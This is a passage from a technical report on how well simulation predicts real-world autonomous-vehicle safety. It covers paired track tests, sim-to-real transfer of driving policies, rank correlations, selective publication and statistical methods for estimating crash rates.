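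The results are much less reassuring for a developer who wants to rely on simulated passes. The simulations produced about 1,268 passes and only about 26 failures. If 1 in 15 of the passes were unsafe on the track, most of the dangerous scenarios would be ones that had passed in simulation (about 85, compared with about 16 that had failed).

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because ten of the 15 runs used marginally safe scenarios, and the one unsafe run was among them. All five runs of the clearly safe scenarios were safe, but five runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate. A fair estimate would have required a random sample of simulated passes.

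### How much the track runs varied

The track results varied so much between runs that a single run would have been a poor reference. In one scenario that was unsafe in simulation, the car hit the dummy in one run and stayed at least 6.2 metres away in another. In a marginally safe scenario, the minimum distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. In the one false pass, the minimum distance was 5.9 metres in simulation and 1.9 metres on the track.

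Some of this variation came from the test equipment. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so an operator started it by hand at the end of a countdown. To separate such errors from the simulator's, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from the track. The simulated car's path still differed from the real one by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 metres, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

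The safety criterion uses the pedestrian's distance from the car's centre, so it doesn't account for the car's shape. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, but the side is only 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre is therefore 0.3 metres from the bumper if they are directly in front of the car, but 1.45 metres from the side if they are directly beside it. Both count as unsafe. One of the five unsafe runs in the bottom row fell short of the limit by only 6 centimetres, so a slightly lower limit would have raised the false-alarm rate from 3 in 8 to 4 in 8.

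Fremont and colleagues also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues did not diagnose the simulated failures in the same way, so a simulated run and its matching track run may both have been unsafe for different reasons. If Apollo detected the simulated pedestrian reliably but planned badly, fixing the planner would remove the simulated failure but could leave the real one.

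### Real cars in virtual traffic

About eight people spent half a day setting up this one scenario and another half day completing around 25 runs. IPG Automotive's *The Vehicle-in-the-Loop Method* argues that a test track can coordinate only a few moving objects at once, and that cross traffic at a junction is almost impossible to test without simulation. The company sells simulation tools, but the effort needed for a single dummy supports its point.

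Vehicle-in-the-loop testing avoids this effort, because the car can drive on an empty proving ground and react to virtual traffic. One such platform is AD-VILS, developed by Oh. According to a 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, its motion, positioning and control computer are real, while the traffic and sensor inputs are simulated. It can therefore reveal a slow brake or unstable steering, but not a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun.

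Because part of the test is simulated, the platform needs checking against fully real driving. *XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025), from Kookmin University in Seoul, extends Oh's method for this check. Engineers drive a scenario several times with real surroundings and several times with virtual ones. They compare real runs with each other, virtual runs with each other, and real runs with virtual ones. The differences between real runs show how much the car varies on its own, and a virtual test can't reasonably be expected to match real driving more closely than that. Neither the Monza comparison, which had a single recorded lap, nor the Donkey Car pairs had such a baseline.

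The method scores the similarity of two recorded signals, such as speed or distance to the car ahead, by averaging three measures:

$S = \frac{1}{3}\left[f_1 + (1-f_2) + (1-f_3)\right]$

Here $f_1$ is the correlation between the signals, and $f_2$ is the sum of their absolute differences divided by the sum of the absolute values of the reference signal. The last measure, $f_3$, combines an error in size with an error in timing. Identical signals score 1.

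Two signals can have a high similarity score and still differ in an important way. If one signal is 10% larger than the other throughout, the correlation is 1, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both 0.1, so $S = (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.93$. Suppose the signals are the car's braking deceleration, which is 6.6 m/s² for a virtual obstacle but only 6 m/s² for a real one. From 90 km/h, the car stops in about 47 metres in the virtual test and 52 metres in the real one. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car stops in time in the virtual test but hits the real obstacle.

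*XILS Credibility Assessment* also notes that most earlier checks of such platforms covered only low speeds and focused on driver-assistance functions. It concludes from its own tests that speed is not a dominant factor in the assessment, so one representative speed is enough. This would save a lot of track time, but it is risky as a general rule. If the virtual traffic reaches the policy a tenth of a second late, the car has moved one metre at 36 km/h and three metres at 108 km/h. The conclusion also doesn't apply to a fully simulated car, because a real car supplies the correct tyre forces at every speed and a vehicle model may not. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that whether results transfer to real vehicles depends on the platform and scenario.

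Engineers without a proving ground can put the car on a dynamometer, a test stand that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) tests openpilot on a physical car this way. The driving software sends commands through the car's own data network, and the measured response moves the car in the simulator. The study rates this as the most realistic of its three set-ups, but also the slowest and most expensive, so it combines the dynamometer with a much faster test that moves openpilot's perception network along a fixed path. The faster test is open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would recover from an error. The dynamometer can't test the car's grip in bends, because the car builds up no sideways acceleration on the stand.

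### Scale, speed and the choice of scenarios

A model car exaggerates some problems and hides others. At 1.4 metres per second, a 1:16 car covers half its own length in a tenth of a second, just as a full-size car does at about 80 km/h. Delays in the camera or steering therefore matter about as much as they would in a full-size car at that speed. But the model car's sideways acceleration, $v^2/R$, is only a sixteenth as large, because its speed and turning radius are both a sixteenth of the full-size car's.

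In the four-arrangement experiments, the car averaged about 0.6 metres per second and had a turning radius of just over a metre, which gives a sideways acceleration of roughly 0.3 m/s², too low for the tyres to slip much. Model-car experiments are therefore good for studying how images and delays affect a policy, but a simulator could match them perfectly and still have a tyre model that is useless for emergency manoeuvres.

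The tests at GoMentum used a full-size car, but still at low speed. The site limits cars to less than 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), and the test car was turning at a junction. None of the paired verdicts from these three studies comes from motorway driving or a swerve near the limit of grip. The policies tested also had not learned by trial and error in the simulator under test. A policy trained that way could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, which would make its simulated passes less reliable.

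Researchers can also run paired tests only on scenarios they can stage safely, so paired evidence is scarcest for high-speed crashes and dense traffic, where developers depend most on simulation. Even for easier scenarios, researchers have published few verdicts, although 76 of the studies in the 2026 mapping used a full-size vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues want future benchmarks to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass criterion. That separation would have made the GoMentum results easier to interpret, since the only false pass came from a marginal scenario.

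To show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of simulated passes are false, a developer has to repeat 59 randomly chosen ones with the physical car without a failure, by the same calculation as for repeated simulations. At the 10 to 15 minutes per run that Fremont and colleagues needed, this would take 10 to 15 hours of driving, plus up to half a day of preparation for each scenario that needs a new set-up. The result would hold only for that version of the policy and the kinds of scenario in the sample. With fewer runs, paired results can still help to correct a simulated estimate of the crash rate.

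## Policies trained in simulation and then driven on real roads

Unlike the Volvo network, which learned from recorded human driving, many policies learn in the simulator itself, often through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good driving. Researchers have put a number of these policies in real cars, and some drove well. Those drives show that a simulator can train a policy that works on the road, but not that the simulator's scores predict how well policies will drive there. Developers rely on those predictions when they choose between policies in simulation.

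### Ranking five policies

To check the predictions, researchers have to score several policies in both places. In this invented example, the score is the percentage of the distance that a policy drives without human intervention:

| Policy | Simulator score | Simulator rank | Road score | Road rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 88 | 3 |
| B | 92 | 2 | 94 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 3 | 91 | 2 |
| D | 80 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
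| E | 60 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, and $n$ is the number of policies. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $r_s = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would give 0.7 or more, so a simulator whose scores were unrelated to road performance would still reach at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

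The rank correlation of 0.7 also depends heavily on the two weak policies, D and E. Without them, it is −0.5. A developer who had already discarded them and picked the policy that scored highest in simulation would deploy the worst of the remaining three on real roads. Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their order, is 0.98 for all five policies, which makes this problem even harder to see.

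*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which deals with robot arms, uses a further measure, the mean maximum rank violation, to show how much a wrong order matters. For each policy, researchers find the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. They then average these gaps over all the policies. In the example, the gaps are 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0 points, so the average is 3 points, a fairly small error even though the simulator gets the order wrong.

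A simulator can also rank policies correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. In *DREAM* (2026), another robot-arm study, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, but the simulator ranked the three policies correctly on both tasks. With only three policies, a random order would be right one time in six.

### How a policy gets from the simulator to the road

Two techniques do most of the work. In domain randomization, developers vary the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next and look for the policy $\pi$ that does best on average:

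$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$

Here $\xi$ is one set of simulator settings, such as the light, the tyre grip and the steering delay, $p$ is the distribution the developers draw it from, and $J$ is the reward the policy earns under those settings. If the real car falls within the range of settings, it is one more variation. The method does not protect against differences between the simulator and the real car that the developers did not think to vary.

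A policy that has to cope with steering delays from 0 to 0.2 seconds must steer more cautiously than one tuned to a delay of exactly 0.1 seconds. In a simulator with the delay fixed at 0.1 seconds, the tuned policy will probably score higher, even if the cautious one would do better in a real car with a delay of 0.15 seconds.

The other technique is to give the policy an intermediate representation instead of the raw camera image. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Koltun and colleagues used a separate network, trained on real street images, to label every pixel as road or not road. The labels look much the same in CARLA and on real roads. Their policy, trained only in CARLA, turned the labels into two points for the vehicle to drive through, and a simple controller handled the steering and throttle.

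Müller and colleagues tested their policy on a one-fifth-scale truck in 11 road-following trials of 10 to 50 metres. The policy completed all 11, while the best policy that worked directly from images completed three (27%). Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. Among the image-based policies that output waypoints, the plain version failed every simulated trip in unfamiliar weather, and domain randomization helped. On the truck, however, the plain version was the best of the image-based policies. Müller and colleagues suspect this was chance, and they may well be right, since it completed only three trials.

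In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) kept the camera images but trained a network to translate between cartoon-like simulated scenes and real ones, and to steer from what the two have in common. Their full-size car drove 3 km without an intervention, covering the same 250-metre private lane 12 times at 10 km/h with no traffic. They also tested it on empty side streets in Cambridge, where the policy worked only when the network translated the scene correctly. The safety driver had to take over when the network translated a parked car into footpath.

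A few years later, a team at MIT built its simulator from recorded drives, an early form of the reconstructed scenes described above. In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in this simulator to overtake another car, then tested the policy in a full-size Lexus. The safety driver intervened in 3 of 63 trials (5%), compared with interventions in 13% to 17% of simulated attempts. However, a simulated intervention meant any contact between the cars, while a real one meant that the driver took over. The real car also started from harder positions and drove at about 15 km/h, half the speed at which the team had recorded its data. Because of these differences, the two rates can't show whether the simulator was pessimistic. The team also tested only one policy on the road, so the results can't show whether the simulator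 ranks policies correctly.

### Ten models on nine routes

The best early test of how well simulator results predict real driving is *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained ten models in CARLA, using different combinations of techniques, and drove them in a full-size car on nine routes totalling about 2.5 km. They made more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h, four or five for each model on each route.

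Osiński and colleagues concluded that simulation results predicted road results poorly among policies above a threshold of decent driving. They don't give a correlation coefficient. This is the case that matters, as with policies A, B and C in the invented example, because a policy that can't stay on the road is easy to reject. Some of the disagreement is noise, because they tested in real traffic and the safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky. The models were trained without other vehicles.

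Osiński and colleagues had mixed results with randomization. The model trained with the least visual randomization learned faster in simulation but drove the worst of the ten on the road. But two models trained with randomized steering response, delay and speed also drove badly on the road. The researchers suspect that these random variations matched the real car poorly, or that the networks had too much capacity and overfitted.

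One fault carried over from simulation to the real car. The reward encouraged the car to follow straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a kerb. The real car drove over the kerb, as the simulated one had, and the researchers noticed the mistake only then. The simulator had predicted the car's behaviour correctly but scored it as good driving.

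### Failures that were missing from the simulator

Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues at Bosch deliberately used a very simple simulator in *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023). They trained a planner for roundabouts on about 3,000 simulated sequences, which an ordinary computer can generate in hours. The planner's input was a top-down grid showing the map, the route and the surrounding vehicles. Whenever a version passed its tests in simulation, they drove it in a real car around Renningen, Germany, and then added whatever had gone wrong to the simulator.

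On the road, the planner reacted to vehicles in a nearby car park and had trouble with vehicles of unfamiliar sizes. Neither problem had appeared in simulation, because the simulator had no stray parked vehicles and too little variety in vehicle size. The engineers added randomly placed parked vehicles to the simulator and varied vehicle lengths from 4 to 6 metres and widths from 1 to 3 metres. After several rounds of such changes, the car completed about nine in ten staged drives without intervention, with no separate safety system to correct it.

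Stoll and colleagues conclude that a simple simulator can be a good enough proxy for real driving if developers keep comparing it with the road and extending it. This is a sensible way to develop a planner, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator predicts real driving, because the developers learned about each failure from the road. Once engineers have added parked cars to the simulator, its agreement with the road on parked cars is little evidence that it would predict a new kind of failure.

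Simulation was also a poor guide to choosing the grid resolution. In an automated search in simulation, a grid four times coarser appeared sufficient, but the real car drove more smoothly and kept a more comfortable distance from the vehicle ahead with a finer grid.

### The simulator's favourite came second

A study at Siemens scored three steering policies in both places and shows how a ranking can reverse. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, trained policies to follow a given path with a small electric car, the SimRod. The policies received position and motion data, not images. One learned on a kinematic single-track model, which ignores tyre slip. The others learned on a digital twin with 15 degrees of freedom, whose mass, tyre stiffness and other properties the researchers randomized. Two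 of the three also trained on paths recorded with the real car. All three then drove in the detailed simulator and in a car park in Leuven:

| Policy | Average lateral error in simulation | Average lateral error on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track model, with recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Digital twin, with recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Digital twin, simulated paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

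A developer who chose a policy by its simulated results would have installed the single-track policy and got an error 14 cm larger than necessary on the real car. Voogd and colleagues explain the reversal much as the steering-delay example would suggest. The simulated test used fixed vehicle properties, so training a policy to tolerate many different cars reduced its accuracy there but improved it on the real car.

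The rank correlation is 0.5, but with three policies that means only that two neighbours swapped places. The comparison is also uneven, because the simulated averages cover eight scenarios while the real ones cover four paths, or three for the single-track policy. Counting only the three shared paths doesn't change the order on the car, although on one of them the single-track policy did slightly better than the overall winner (57 cm against 59 cm). The car's steering wheel also locked at random in some trials. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often reversals happen, though it is good evidence that they can happen in practice.

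### Predicting driving from recordings

Some researchers skip the simulator and try to predict how a policy will drive from offline metrics, which come from open-loop tests on recorded images. These metrics need few resources and use real images, but they don't measure how errors build up once the policy is in control.

Bewley and colleagues compared six policies on recordings of human driving and on a private lane. For the recordings, the plain error is the average difference between a policy's steering and the human driver's. The balanced error gives gentle and sharp steering equal weight, because most recorded frames show a car going nearly straight.

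| Policy | Plain error | Balanced error | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 |
| Simulator policy, unchanged | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 |
| Simulator policy, real images translated to simulated | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 |
| Trained on simulated images translated to real | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 |
| Trained to match image features | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 |
| Joint translation and steering | 0.081 | 0.087 | No intervention in 3,000 |

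Plain error ranks the policy that never steers as the best. Balanced error does better, with a rank correlation of 0.71 with the road results, but it ranks the only policy that could actually drive the lane third. Bewley and colleagues reasonably concluded that the metrics were not predictive, and their results show that a coefficient of 0.7 can be misleading. Osiński and colleagues found more support for a similar metric. On seven routes, models whose steering was closer to a human reference drive also drove further without intervention, though the researchers call this result statistically weak.

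In October 2025, a team at Boston University published a much larger comparison. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, took 82 variants of a driving network, calculated offline metrics for each, and had each drive in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions, then averages over the routes. The Pearson correlations with this score were:

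| Offline metric | What it counts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized classification error | Frames where the command falls in the wrong one of three classes (such as left, straight, right) | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | Frames where the command is off by more than 10% of the correct value | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | Ordinary errors, weighted by how unsure the network is | 0.69 |

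They measured uncertainty as Stocco and colleagues did with the Donkey Car, by switching off random parts of the network and calculating the variance $u_i$ of its answers. The new metric is

$\sum_t \beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t\right]$

where the $L_t$ are ordinary errors, $\beta_t$ their weights, and $\gamma$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. An error at a confusing junction therefore counts for more than the same error on an empty road. With several separately trained networks in place of the random switching, the correlation rose to 0.80.

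A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation in driving scores, and it may overstate how well the metric helps a developer choose between good policies. Many of the 82 variants were the same network at different stages of training, or with 10% to 30% of its parts switched off during the test. Aich and colleagues chose these variants to cover a wide range of performance, but a wide range raises the correlation, as policies D and E did in the example. The metric's weights are also tuned, so the fairest test would use networks that played no part in the tuning.

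Aich and colleagues then repeated the comparison with small real vehicles. On a level floor under constant light, with toy robots and dinosaurs crossing in front of the vehicle, an uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with all five driving measures. With a converted radio-controlled car on an unevenly paved pedestrian plaza, the weighted error best predicted whether the car finished its route, but the unweighted error better predicted the driving score. Aich and colleagues name full-size vehicles as future work. They tested whether recordings predict driving, in CARLA and on small cars, but not whether CARLA's scores predict the small cars' scores.

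### Road drives in 2025 and 2026

Policies trained in simulation are still rarely transferred to full-size vehicles. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the overwhelming majority of reinforcement learning studies of driving tested policies only in simulation. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) likewise describe road tests without further real-world training as very limited. They moved a policy from CARLA to a Ford E-Transit van, which followed another car, avoided obstacles and stopped at stop signs. One program converted the van's camera image into the kind of top-down map the policy had been trained on in CARLA, and another converted the policy's commands into ones suited to the van. Adapting this system to a new vehicle takes about 30 minutes of calibration. Huang and colleagues call the drives a proof of concept.

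*MILER* (2026) tested a policy trained on a billion simulated samples. The policy drove two vehicles around a 3 km track, three times each, without intervention. The second vehicle's wheelbase is 10% longer than the one in the simulator, so the same wheel angle produces a turn about 10% wider, but the policy still got comparable results. Driving 18 km without an intervention is a good result for a single track, but it is statistically compatible with an average of one intervention every 6 km.

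*DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself, with extensive domain randomization. Its developers put the policy on a small fleet and present a video of it driving on a crowded urban road. The video can show that the policy coped with that road on that day, but it gives no intervention rate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the published results of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, by researchers who wanted to put a similar policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

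In all three successful transfers, the policy worked from a simplified description of the scene. Other programs had to produce that description from real sensor data, and the policy's simulator score doesn't account for their mistakes.

*Sim2Val* (2025), the closest recent work on correlation between simulator and road results, covers a single end-to-end policy. Researchers took events such as junctions, bends and stops from the policy's road tests, replayed the first two seconds of each in a simulator, and let the policy drive the next eight. Measures such as distance from the lane centre correlated highly between road and simulator.

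This is a correlation across events. A sharp bend makes most policies drift, both in simulation and on the road, so the errors rise and fall together from one event to the next. The correlation helps a developer find difficult places. The researchers would have to drive a second policy, and preferably several more, through the same kinds of event to learn whether policies that do better in the simulator also do better on the road. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a rank correlation between simulator and road results for several policies on a full-size car.

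### A realism score of 99.7%

Some companies say that their simulators already match the road almost perfectly. The best-known figure comes from Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company believes its simulation can prove that its trucks are safe without long road tests. Its founder explains the figure in a blog post. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes rebuilding a real drive in the simulator, letting the same software drive the rebuilt scene for tens of seconds, and comparing the two paths:

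$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$

This is a paired comparison of one driving system's closed-loop paths, which is much better than comparing images or overall statistics. The five examples in the post score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and Waabi reports an average of 99.7% on its website.

The post doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a truck that covers 500 metres could be 1.5 metres from its real path on average and still score 99.7%. An error of that size hardly matters along the direction of travel, but sideways it would put part of the truck in the next lane, because a truck 2.6 metres wide has only about half a metre to spare on each side of a 3.7-metre lane.

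An average also hides rare failures. Suppose the paths match exactly in 99 of 100 scenarios, and in the last one the real truck brakes hard for a piece of tyre that the simulated truck never detects, so the paths differ by 30%. The score is again 99.7%, although the simulator missed the only failure in the set. Urtasun calls the tests extensive but doesn't give the number of scenarios or how many real failures the simulator reproduced. Without those figures, 99.7% shows that the truck usually follows nearly the same path in both places. That is plausible for motorway driving but is little evidence of safety. Waabi could answer most of these questions by publishing the four counts of a paired test, and simulator and road scores for several releases of its software.

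### Which successes get published

Readers who know only the published transfers will overestimate how reliably transfer works. If each policy that does well in simulation has a 20% chance of completing a demonstration route, a laboratory that tries ten has an 89% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation as for repeated simulations. If the laboratory publishes only one successful drive, readers see a real result but not how the other nine policies did.

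In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) describe this kind of selection as common practice for walking robots. Late in training, the reward goes up and down without a clear trend, so researchers have many versions of the policy with similar scores. They typically try several on the robot and keep one that works. Khor and Weng call this cherry-picking and note that publications don't seem to discuss it. Driving researchers face the same choice. Voogd and colleagues mention a second learning algorithm that produced no policies safe enough to transfer, but researchers usually report such a failure in one sentence, without figures.

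Researchers rarely road-test a policy that did badly in simulation, so they seldom find out whether it would have driven well on real roads. The policies they do test have similar simulated scores, and some scored well by luck or by exploiting an error in the simulator. This selection lowers the correlation between simulated and real performance among the tested policies, and it makes the top policy's simulated score too high an estimate of its real performance.

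Researchers can solve both problems by settling the list of policies before the first drive, including a few that did only moderately well in simulation, and reporting every result. Results from ten models, including their failures, as in the 2019 experiments, are more useful for judging a simulator than a video of one flawless drive.

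## Estimating a crash rate from simulated results

A developer who has picked the best of several policies still doesn't know how often it will crash. Serious crashes are so rare that most test drives contain none, so the estimate has to start from what can be inferred from a long drive without a crash.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of causing a death in every mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-np}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

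$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

To show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the fleet has to drive about 474 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. By the same method, showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles if its true death rate is 20% lower.

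Estimating the rate of less severe events takes far fewer miles. About 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Fleets have also grown since 2016, and Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles are more than enough to compare injury rates. But even without a single death, those miles would only show that the death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit that is still higher than the human rate used in the calculation.

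*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, argues that developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road, and proposes measuring how much the driving adds to their confidence. For example, a car's true rate might be either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles. After 50 million miles without a death, a developer who first thought the two equally likely should be 90% sure of the lower rate, and one who was already 95% sure of it should be 99.4% sure. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one. If the 95% came from a simulator that can't produce the most dangerous failures, both it and the 99.4% are too high.

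### What a million simulated runs leave open

Simulated miles are cheap, so a developer might try to drive the 300 million miles in a simulator. But the failure rate that matters is

$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} + b$

where $b$ is the simulator's bias. In paired pass-or-fail tests, $b$ is the share of all tests that show false confidence minus the share that are false alarms. The bias therefore can't be larger than the share of false confidence.

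If a policy completes a million simulated runs without a failure, the 3/n rule bounds $p_{\text{sim}}$ at 3 in a million. If the developer also runs 50 randomly chosen tests on the real car and every verdict agrees with the simulator's, the same rule bounds the share of false confidence at 3/50, or 6%. The real failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. A billion simulated runs would lower the bound on $p_{\text{sim}}$ to 3 in a billion, but the bound on the real failure rate would stay at about 6%.

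The million simulated runs add nothing to this bound. Since the policy never failed in simulation, the 50 agreements were all passes, and 50 real passes give a bound of 6% without any simulator. To bound the bias at 3 in a million, the developer would need a million real tests without a failure, and those tests would be sufficient evidence without the simulator. A simulator can improve the bound only if the developer assumes something about its errors or measures something that varies from test to test, such as the distance to the nearest car.

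Six per cent is also the result for a perfect record, which the paired tests at GoMentum did not achieve.

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example of bias. They simulated motorway traffic with a model of human drivers. A neural network predicted the average and spread of a driver's acceleration over the next 0.2 seconds, and the program drew the acceleration at random from a distribution with that average and spread. With a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the simulated drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 0.085 crashes per million miles, but the real rate that Chen and colleagues use for comparison is about 2 per million, more than 20 times the bound. Simulating more miles without a crash would have lowered the bound and widened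 this gap.

They then replaced the Gaussian with a curve that makes extreme accelerations more common. The share of deviations larger than $\sigma$ predicted standard deviations is

$\delta(\sigma) = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k}$

With $a = 5$ and $k = -0.21$, which are close to the average fit, 3.7% of deviations exceed five predicted standard deviations, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. The new simulation produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which does not differ significantly from the real rate.

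This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the curve's shape. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.2 instead of the expected 1, so the network seems to have predicted too small a spread. A Gaussian with only its width corrected would put about 2% of deviations beyond the same point. The match with the real rate is also approximate, because the recordings come from German motorways, while the comparison rate is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure for all US roads. Whatever the exact cause, the 35 million crash-free miles came from an error in the driver model.

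### How often each scenario happens

Developers rarely simulate ordinary driving mile by mile. They usually run selected scenarios, many of them chosen because they are dangerous, and to get a crash rate they have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs on the road:

$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_i (\text{occurrences of scenario } i \text{ per mile}) \times (\text{crash probability in scenario } i)$

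In this invented set of 1,000 simulated tests, the policy crashes 28 times:

| Scenario | Tests | Crashes | Occurrences per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 500 | 25 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 300 | 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Following a car | 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 0.2 crashes per million miles. But for car-following, 200 runs without a crash only put an upper bound of 1.5% on the probability of a crash each time the scenario occurs. Since it occurs 10,000 times per million miles, this allows up to 150 crashes per million miles. Car-following therefore contributes almost all the uncertainty, even though it seemed least worth testing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 crashes per million miles would require 300,000 simulated runs without a crash.

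The scenario frequencies come from recordings of traffic, and any error in them affects the estimated crash rate. If close cut-ins are twice as common as the developer assumes, they cause twice as many crashes as estimated.

Researchers can check a traffic model by comparing the crash rate of its simulated human drivers with that of real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports such a check at one roundabout, where simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km and real traffic had 1.21. The model also reproduced the types and severities of crashes in police reports. This is good evidence that the model generates dangerous situations about as often as they occur at that roundabout, but it doesn't show how people there would behave around an automated car.

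### Importance sampling

A developer can also make rare events more common in the simulator and correct for the change afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation $x$ in ordinary driving and $q(x)$ its probability in the modified simulator. The estimated crash probability is

$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$

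where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash in a situation that the simulator makes 1,000 times too common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

For example, a dangerous cut-in might happen on one trip in 10,000, and the policy might crash on 10% of those trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips, so 1,000 ordinary simulated trips would almost certainly contain no crash. If the developer puts a cut-in into half of them, about 50 trips end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

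The method works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every situation in which the car could crash. Even then, a poor choice of $q$ can make the test miss most of the risk. Suppose the same policy also crashes on one in 10,000 trips without a cut-in, perhaps because it misreads a road sign. These crashes are ten times as common as the cut-in crashes. But the 1,000 test trips include only 500 without a cut-in, and there is a 95% chance that none of those crashes. If none does, the developer would report one crash in 100,000 trips, with a narrow interval, although the true rate is 11 in 100,000.

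### Background cars trained to cause crashes

Real traffic involves many decisions by many drivers, so a test cannot simply make one cut-in more common. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that a test can need only a few hostile manoeuvres in otherwise normal traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when a background car should make such a manoeuvre. In training, they discarded more than 99% of time steps because no crash was near. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios $p/q$ for every decision in it. Most of these ratios are 1 because most decisions keep their natural probabilities.

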